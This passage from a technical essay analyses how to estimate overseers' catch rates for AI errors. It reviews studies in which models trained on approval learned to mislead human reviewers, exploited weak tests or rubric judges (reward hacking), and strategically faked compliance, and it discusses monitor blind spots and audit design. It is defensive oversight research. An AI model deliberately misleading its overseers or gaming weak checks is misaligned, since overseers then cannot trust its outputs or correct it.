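| Story questions, reward based on judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Greater ability can't easily explain the rise, because the models' accuracy barely improved. Reviewers didn't try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on story questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

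Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, using the answer key for the stories and the full set of tests for the programs. The miss rate rose much less with these models. The programming comparison is more informative because both models produced the same kind of output and only the tests used to set the reward differed. On the story questions, rewarding correctness also removed any reward for a good argument, so reviewers may have rejected more answers simply because the arguments were poor.

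These results match the predictions for training on approval. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. The training program cut the stories so short that in about 86 to 88 percent of examples the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model did not receive the story at all. Training could therefore reward an argument for being persuasive but had little way to reward it for being correct.

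Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general-preference reward, giving both models the full stories and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. They did not repeat the human study, rerun the other story condition or retrain the programming model, although they found the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

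The original miss rates still show that training can make a model's errors harder for people to catch on the same tasks. They are a poor guide to the size of the effect when the model has enough information to earn its reward by being right. The corrected run doesn't establish that size either, because nobody measured how often people missed its remaining errors. A model can become much more accurate and the mistakes it still makes can be mostly convincing ones, as in the example of answers A and B.

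Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. They dispute the size of the effect and the description of the setup as standard. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on feedback raised evaluators' satisfaction and made several kinds of misleading language more common on one benchmark, but it did not measure how often people missed an error.

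### Later tests with automated overseers

More recent experiments mostly replace the human reviewer with software tests or another model. This makes it easier to vary the overseer and the training, but the results may not hold for human reviewers.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) identified 28 programming tasks whose tests accepted a known wrong fix. Across 134 public sets of results from AI systems, the average pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on those tasks than on others that people had rated equally difficult. The gap could come from systems exploiting the weak tests, but honest errors would produce one too, because a weak test accepts more wrong fixes even from a system that has never encountered it.

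In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 basic Python tasks under two conditions. One rewarded programs for passing each task's original tests, about three on average. The other rewarded them for passing a separate set of about a hundred tests. Before training, Zhang sampled programs from each model and recorded the tasks on which programs passed the original tests but failed the larger set.

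This early check was a good predictor of where the original tests would reward incorrect programs during training, with a correlation of 0.80, or 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. But the share of rewards going to these programs did not grow over 400 training steps, and the untrained models had already produced the same wrong outputs. Models rewarded for passing the original tests were only 0.2 points less accurate on new tasks than models rewarded for passing the larger set.

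The programs that passed weak tests were therefore mostly mistakes the models would have made without the training. Training had not made these mistakes more common, but they still clustered where the overseer was weak, even when difficulty was held fixed. Someone who saw only the trained model might have blamed the training. Zhang limits this conclusion to small models, short tasks and brief training. The count also includes some correct programs. An audit of one model's 2,821 rewarded cases confirmed that about 48 percent were wrong.

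In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) also replaced the overseer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, with an AI overseer marking each response against a list of criteria. The weak overseer was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a reference panel of three leading models checked the criteria for which the overseer had newly given credit.

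| Overseer used in training | New credits that the whole panel rejected, medicine | New credits that the whole panel rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share of undeserved credits can rise even if errors are no harder to catch. Suppose the weak overseer gives 20 undeserved credits in every period, while real improvements fall from 30 to 10. The undeserved share then rises from 40 to 67 percent. On a separate medical benchmark, however, the model trained with the weak overseer eventually lost a quarter of its earlier gains. Running out of improvements would explain a plateau but not a decline, so the training probably did some harm.

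The weak overseer gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the two made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Those proportions also barely changed during training. A replacement overseer can therefore catch many more errors and still share the original's blind spots. If it also misses an error, that doesn't show the task was simply hard.

Training on an imperfect overseer does not always do damage. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared several imperfect overseers with an exact check of whether a model's explanations were faithful. When the overseer could not detect padding, the measured reward became nearly perfect while the true score lagged behind. With a model as the judge, training worked about as well as it did with the exact check. The effect seems to depend on what the overseer misses, not only on how often it is wrong.

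Difficulty and training on approval can also act together. *Checking the Checkers* describes models trained on logic puzzles with a checker that checked only the final labels. On up to 74 percent of the hard puzzles, one model listed the labels without finding the general rule the puzzle asked for. An answer that passes without the rule helps a model more when it can't find the rule, so training may have the largest effect where difficulty already causes the most errors.

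### Evidence of intent

None of these experiments establishes that a model chose to mislead its overseer. A direct way to check is to look for signs of intent inside the model, and Wen and colleagues tested one such method. It detected almost perfectly when a model was writing flawed code that it had been trained to produce in response to a hidden trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the wrong programs from their own approval-trained model.

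The two kinds of error may therefore leave different traces, as we would expect if only one was deliberate. But the method starts from two generic examples, in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is a helpful AI. A signal built from these could miss many kinds of intent, so its failure on the second model is weak evidence that no intent was present.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examined whether training on preferences makes models more likely to "fake", or deliberately give a faulty answer while appearing to comply with a harmful request. Across six publicly available models, those trained on preferences faked no more often than those trained only to imitate examples. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect, but the result suggests that researchers should not treat deliberate errors as simply a stronger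 form of the errors that training selects because raters approve of them.

### When deliberate errors look easier to catch

Pooling each model's errors into a single catch rate can reverse the result of a comparison between a cooperative model and a deceptive one. In the earlier pool of easy, medium and hard tasks, the cooperative model makes most of its errors on hard tasks. Suppose the deceptive model makes deliberate errors at the same rate on every task, so the share of its errors at each difficulty matches the share of tasks at that difficulty.

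| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of honest errors | 13% | 33% | 54% | 100% |
| Catch rate for honest errors | 90% | 70% | 30% | 51% |
| Share of deliberate errors | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Catch rate for deliberate errors | 75% | 50% | 20% | 62% |

The overseer catches a smaller share of the deliberate errors than of the honest ones at every level of difficulty. Overall, though, it catches 62 percent of the deliberate errors and only 51 percent of the honest ones, because 60 percent of the deliberate errors are on easy tasks, compared with 13 percent of the honest errors. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

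Reweighting removes the difference in location. It combines the catch rates for deliberate errors using the shares of honest errors:

0.13 × 75% + 0.33 × 50% + 0.54 × 20% = 37%

If the deliberate errors had fallen on the same mix of tasks as the honest ones, the overseer would have caught 37 percent of them, 14 points fewer than it caught of the honest ones. If the honest errors had instead been spread evenly over the tasks, the overseer would have caught 78 percent of them, 16 points more than the 62 percent it caught of the deliberate ones. The two gaps differ slightly because the difference in catch rates varies between task classes, but in both comparisons the overseer catches a smaller share of the deliberate errors.

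The pooled figure of 62 percent is still the right forecast of what share of deliberate errors the overseer will catch if they fall evenly over the tasks. But it can't show whether those errors are subtler than honest ones. A laboratory that used it for that purpose would conclude that its oversight works better against deception than against ordinary mistakes.

A gap can remain after reweighting even without intent, because reweighting adjusts only for the three levels of difficulty. The second model may make more of its errors in a field the overseer doesn't know, or its developers may have trained it on approval for longer. Comparing errors on identical tasks, as Wen and colleagues did, removes differences in subject and difficulty, but not in training or ability.

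Reweighting also relies heavily on the classes where the second model made few errors. In a sample of 100 deliberate errors, only 10 would be on hard tasks, but the catch rate for those 10 would get 54 percent of the weight.

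## Estimating a catch rate that allows for difficulty

A sound estimate of the catch rate requires enough known errors at every level of difficulty, including errors the overseer accepted. Accepted errors are harder to collect because people seldom re-examine an output that has passed review.

### Reporting by difficulty class

Researchers can start by reporting a separate catch rate for each class of difficulty, along with the false-alarm rate and the number of errors behind each figure. For the earlier pool of 10,000 tasks, they would report catch rates of 90 percent on easy tasks, 70 percent on medium ones and 30 percent on hard ones, alongside the overall 51 percent. Someone whose model makes a different mix of errors can then reweight the figures to match that mix.

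The separate rates can also be used to judge how much a change in the mix could affect the overall catch rate. The overall rate is a weighted average of the class rates, so it lies between the lowest and the highest. With class rates of 90, 70 and 30 percent, a new mix could put it anywhere from 30 to 90 percent. If the class rates were 62, 60 and 57 percent, no mix of the three classes could move it by more than 5 points, and assuming that errors and misses are independent would do little harm. This assumes that the rate within each class is fixed, which is only roughly true if the classes are broad.

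The difficulty classes must not depend on the overseer's verdicts. If researchers call a task hard whenever the overseer rejects the answer, the catch rate will be 100 percent on hard tasks and zero on easy ones, however good the overseer is. Asking overseers to rate difficulty after they have judged the answer is a milder form of the same mistake. Setting the classes beforehand is safer, using other solvers' failure rates or ratings from people who have not seen the answers.

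If neither is available, researchers may have to use a proxy for difficulty, such as task length. In *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, Bishop and Strigini (2014) found that the number of known faults in 96 industrial control programs rose roughly in proportion to program size. They caution that nobody has validated size as a measure of difficulty.

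### Auditing what the overseer accepted

In the pool of 10,000 outputs, 920 are wrong. The overseer rejects 468 of these, along with 300 correct outputs, and accepts the other 9,232. Suppose the laboratory reviews every rejection. It then knows about the 468 catches but not about the 452 wrong outputs that the overseer accepted.

If 100 of those missed errors surface later, say through users' complaints, the apparent catch rate is 468 out of 568, or 82 percent. If an expert instead audits 500 accepted outputs drawn at random, the expert should find about 24 errors, or 4.8 percent. Applying that share to all 9,232 accepted outputs gives about 443 missed errors and a catch rate of 51 percent. By chance, the estimate could fall anywhere from about 42 to 61 percent, still far below 82 percent.

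The estimate relies on the audited outputs having been drawn at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what audited outputs establish by themselves from what random sampling adds. The expert has not seen 8,732 of the accepted outputs, so the audit results by themselves are compatible with anywhere from 24 to 8,756 missed errors, or a catch rate anywhere from 95 down to 5 percent. Random sampling makes nearly all of that range very unlikely. If the expert had picked 500 outputs that looked convenient to check, there would be no such reason to narrow the range.

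Sometimes the expert cannot decide whether an output is right. *KernelAudit* (2026), which evaluates programs that validate AI-written code for graphics chips, counts all unresolved cases first as correct and then as wrong. If our expert found 24 errors and could not settle another 10 outputs, this method would give an estimated catch rate between 43 and 51 percent, before allowing for chance.

### An audit of cardiology answers

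*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports an audit of this kind. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked individual claims in the answers against passages from European guidelines. The researchers repeated this three times with each of four methods for finding relevant passages.

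A review of all 606 rejected claims found that only 284 contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 were consistent with them, and the rest followed a different source or an older version. Counting every rejection as a catch would have roughly doubled the number of errors credited to the overseer, so an audit has to cover rejections too.

For the accepted claims, a second model rechecked a sample of 300 and disputed 11. A doctor then reviewed all 11 disputed claims and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 were wrong, and 2 of the 89. Counting all 100 claims equally would give an error rate of 5 percent, but that gives the disputed claims too much weight. Masimov and colleagues instead weighted each group by its share of the 300:

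(289/300) × 2.2% + (11/300) × 27.3% = 3.2%

They call this figure the miss rate, but it is the share of accepted claims that are wrong. The checker had accepted 14,274 claims, so the figure implies about 450 missed errors, compared with 284 caught. The catch rate would then be about 39 percent. This calculation is rough because it leaves out claims that the checker marked as unverifiable and assumes that the doctor's standard matches the guidelines'.

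The estimated catch rate is also very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the share of wrong claims runs from 0.7 to 6.7 percent, which corresponds to catch rates from about 75 down to 23 percent. Each error among the 89 randomly chosen claims stands for about 155 accepted claims, so one more error would have lowered the estimated catch rate to 32 percent, and one fewer would have raised it to 49 percent.

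### Drawing more from hard tasks

In the worked example, a random audit of 500 accepted outputs would include only about 43 from hard tasks, although those tasks contain 77 percent of the missed errors. The laboratory can learn more by drawing extra outputs from hard tasks, then weighting the results to match each difficulty class's share of accepted outputs. Suppose the overseer's 300 false alarms include 150 on easy tasks, 100 on medium ones and 50 on hard ones.

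| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted outputs | 5,742 | 2,690 | 800 | 9,232 |
| Outputs audited | 100 | 200 | 200 | 500 |
| Errors the audit finds | 0 | 7 | 88 | 95 |
| Estimated missed errors | 0 | 94 | 352 | 446 |
| Errors caught by the overseer | 108 | 210 | 150 | 468 |
| Estimated catch rate | 100% | 69% | 30% | 51% |

The fourth row shows the weighting. The expert finds errors in 88 of the 200 hard outputs, or 44 percent, and 44 percent of 800 is 352. Without weighting, the laboratory would apply the overall error rate of 19 percent (95 of 500) to all 9,232 accepted outputs and estimate a catch rate of 21 percent.

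With this design, the estimated number of missed errors has a margin of about 95 either way, compared with about 170 for the simple random audit. A simple random audit would need about 1,400 outputs to be equally precise. But the easy class now has only 100 audited outputs, so even with no errors found among them, up to about 3 percent of the accepted easy outputs, or some 170, could still be wrong.

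Drawing extra outputs from a small class helps only if that class accounts for much of the uncertainty. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by the model's stated confidence, then simulated audits of those answers. They were estimating the model's accuracy, not a catch rate, but the sampling problem is the same. With 200 audited answers, the typical error was 4.6 points when they drew equal numbers from each confidence group and 2.5 points when they drew in proportion to the groups' sizes. Drawing equal numbers did worse because the groups differed greatly in size, so many of the audited answers came from small groups that hardly affected overall accuracy.

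Their results also show that the classes do not have to be accurate. The models they tested were often far too confident, but the estimates had almost no bias, because the audit sampled at random within each class and weighted each class by its actual size. Similarly, a poor measure of difficulty makes the estimate of the overall catch rate less precise but does not bias it. It does make the separate rates for "easy" and "hard" tasks less meaningful.

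### The correction from medical testing

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate a screening test. A biopsy can settle whether a patient has the disease, but doctors mostly biopsy patients who screened positive. This causes *partial verification bias*, for which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983.

Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate the correction with 500 imaginary patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have the disease. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91 percent. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cases with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones, so the scan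 detected 57 percent of all cases.

The same calculation works for an overseer if a wrong output takes the place of the disease and a rejection takes the place of an abnormal scan:

catch rate = (R × r) / (R × r + A × a)

R is the number of rejected outputs, and r is the share of checked rejected outputs that are wrong. A and a are the corresponding figures for accepted outputs. In the worked example, R × r is 468 and A × a is 443, which gives the 51 percent found earlier.

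The correction assumes that whether anyone checks an output depends only on recorded information, such as the overseer's verdict and the difficulty class. Among outputs with the same verdict and class, a wrong one must be no more likely to be checked than a right one. A random audit guarantees this. If the chance of an audit differs between difficulty classes, the laboratory can estimate the errors in each class and add them up, as in the table above.

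Complaints break the assumption because people complain mainly about outputs that are wrong. Suppose users complain about 125 accepted outputs and 100 of them turn out to be wrong. Applying the correction would treat 80 percent of all accepted outputs as wrong and give a catch rate of 6 percent, when the true rate is 51 percent. The same 100 errors gave a catch rate of 82 percent when the laboratory ignored the unchecked outputs.

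*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) recommends verifying a random sample of the people who test negative. Its data come from a prostate cancer screening study that had no such sample. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three screening tests, only one had a biopsy, and he had it because software had detected a lesion on his scan. The correction for verification bias would have to use his result to represent the other 220 men.

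When researchers cannot draw a random sample, the result can depend heavily on their assumptions. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, reanalyse data on a heart scan given to 2,688 patients, of whom 471 had the definitive test. The scan's detection rate is 97.5 percent without correction and 81.9 percent with it. The rate falls to 71.2 percent in a model where a patient's chance of having the definitive test can depend on the disease itself.

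They also describe how to get a range of estimates by varying how strongly an output's chance of being audited depends on whether it is right. In the worked example, if the 500 audited outputs were not a random sample and wrong outputs were twice as likely as right ones to be audited, the catch rate would be about 67 percent. If wrong outputs were half as likely to be audited, it would be about 36 percent.

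### Auditors have blind spots too

The calculation so far assumes that the expert catches every error in the audited outputs. If the expert misses half of them, the audit finds 12 instead of 24, the estimate of missed errors falls to about 222, and the catch rate appears to be 68 percent. Nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. The expert also sees only outputs that the overseer accepted, so their errors are likely to be subtler. If the expert and the overseer have learned the same misconceptions, the expert will also miss the errors that the overseer missed because of them.

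False alarms by the auditor, by contrast, lower the estimate. Suppose the expert finds all 24 errors but wrongly marks 2 percent of the correct outputs as errors. That adds about 10 to the error count, and the estimated catch rate drops to 43 percent. A small false-alarm rate has this large an effect because nearly all accepted outputs are correct.

The laboratory can adjust for both problems if it knows the auditor's own rates:

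share wrong = (share the auditor rejects − auditor's false-alarm rate) / (auditor's catch rate − auditor's false-alarm rate)

But the formula needs the auditor's catch rate for errors that the overseer missed. Suppose the laboratory's expert catches 90 percent of seeded errors but only half of the errors the overseer missed. Adjusting with the 90 percent rate would move the estimate from 68 to 66 percent, still far from 51. To measure the right rate, the laboratory needs a more reliable way to check at least some of the audited outputs. Without one, it can still choose auditors whose knowledge differs from the overseer's, give them more time, and hide the overseer's verdict from them.

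A model could do the auditing while people check only enough of its verdicts to estimate its rates. Choi and colleagues found that this seldom saves human effort. They tested 56 pairings of a model answering MMLU-Pro questions with another model judging the answers. Estimating the judge's rates took fewer human labels than auditing answers directly in only six pairings. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, for example, it was right 84 percent of the time, but the method would have needed about four times as many human labels as a direct audit. On a test with images, none of the 56 pairings saved any labels. These comparisons assume that the answers used to measure the judge's rates are representative, which is hard to ensure here.

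### Tests, proofs and later outcomes

For some tasks, correctness can be checked without relying on an expert's opinion. A programming task may have tests that neither the model nor the overseer has seen, and the laboratory can run them on every output instead of a sample. The catch rate is then only as accurate as the tests, because a program with a bug they miss counts as correct. A machine-checked proof also establishes correctness, once a person has confirmed that the formal statement is the intended one. The resulting catch rate applies only to tasks that have such a check, and those may be easier to oversee than the rest.

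Later outcomes can also show whether an output was right. If a model forecasts next month's sales, the laboratory can eventually grade every forecast, right or wrong, against the actual figures. Bug reports can miss errors, because someone has to run into a bug and recognise it before reporting it.

Relying on such reports would probably distort the catch rates for hard tasks most. Suppose the 100 errors that surface in the worked example are 10 of the 12 missed on easy tasks, 50 of the 90 missed on medium ones and 40 of the 350 missed on hard ones. The apparent catch rate would then be 92 percent on easy tasks, close to the true 90 percent, but 79 percent on hard tasks, where the true rate is 30 percent.

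### Bounds when the distribution of difficulty is unknown

A laboratory may know its model's error rate and its overseer's average miss rate without knowing how either varies from task to task. It can still work out how bad the catch rate could be. Bishop and Strigini do this for two separately developed programs that have the same difficulty function θ. They write pfd₁ for the average chance that one program fails and pfd₂ for the average chance that both fail. If nobody knows anything about θ, the only guarantee is that pfd₂ is no greater than pfd₁, meaning the second program might add nothing. If no input has a difficulty above θ(hi), the bound becomes:

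pfd₂ ≤ θ(hi) × pfd₁

If the lowest difficulty θ(lo) is known as well, the bound is tighter. The worst case has every input at one of the two extremes, because this makes difficulty vary as much as its average allows. If only the ratio k between the highest and lowest difficulty is known, then:

pfd₂ ≤ (k + 1)² / 4k × pfd₁²

For about 3,000 programs written to solve one simple problem, the highest difficulty was 22.8 percent and the lowest 10.1 percent, so k was about 2.25. Two such programs would fail together at most 17 percent more often than if their failures were independent, whatever the mix of inputs.

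A model and its overseer have different functions, e and m, but the same reasoning applies. In the worst case, the tasks with the highest error rates are also those with the highest miss rates. For the pool of 10,000 tasks, the average error rate is 9.2 percent and the average miss rate over tasks is 22 percent. The range for the target catch rate narrows as the laboratory learns more:

| What the laboratory knows | Possible target catch rate |
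|---|---|
| The two averages only | 0–100% |
| Also that no task has a miss rate above 70% | 30–100% |
| Also that every error rate is between 2% and 50%, and every miss rate between 10% and 70% | 40–87% |

The simple forecast of 78 percent and the true rate of 51 percent both lie within the last range, so the laboratory cannot tell from the bounds which is right. It can still use them to make a decision if even 40 percent would be good enough.

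The limits have to hold for every task, which class averages do not guarantee. If the hard class includes tasks with a miss rate of 90 percent, the true catch rate could be below 40 percent. Bishop and Strigini acknowledge that nobody yet has a credible way to estimate such limits for a particular safety system.

### Comparing two methods on the same outputs

Many experiments aim to find out which of two oversight methods is better, which does not require knowing the target catch rate. If both methods judge the same outputs, a difference in the mix of errors cannot explain why one catches more.

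For such a comparison, researchers only need to check the outputs that at least one method rejected. Suppose one method catches 468 errors and the other catches 515 on the same outputs. The second method's catch rate is 10 percent higher in relative terms, whether the outputs contain 600 errors or 6,000, because both rates have the same denominator. Researchers should compare false alarms in the same way.

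*Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* uses this design to compare screening tests. It also gives absolute detection rates, on the grounds that a woman who is negative on all three tests almost certainly does not have the disease. The same inference would be unsafe for AI overseers that share a blind spot.

Masimov and colleagues used the same claims to test their four methods of finding guideline passages. The best method caught 47 of the 59 distinct errors they had confirmed, and the others caught 42 or 43. The 59 include only errors that at least one method had flagged, so if all four methods missed other errors, the best method's true catch rate is lower than 47 out of 59. The methods can still be compared fairly on those claims.

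Paired comparisons can give the wrong answer if the checks used to establish the truth vary in quality. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* warns that researchers may choose the worse of two screening tests when people who test normal on both receive a less sensitive follow-up than everyone else.

Even a fair ranking of methods may not hold for a different mix of errors. Suppose method A is better at catching errors on easy and medium tasks, while method B is better on hard ones. Researchers test both on errors seeded evenly across the pool, so that 60 percent are on easy tasks, 30 percent on medium and 10 percent on hard.

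| Catch rate | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 98% | 90% |
| Medium tasks | 75% | 70% |
| Hard tasks | 30% | 45% |
| All seeded errors | 84% | 80% |
| The model's own errors | 54% | 59% |

Method A catches more of the seeded errors, but method B catches more of the model's own errors, because 54 percent of those are on hard tasks. If one method had the higher catch rate in every class, it would catch more errors on any mix of the three classes, as long as the class rates stayed the same. The size of its advantage would depend on the mix.
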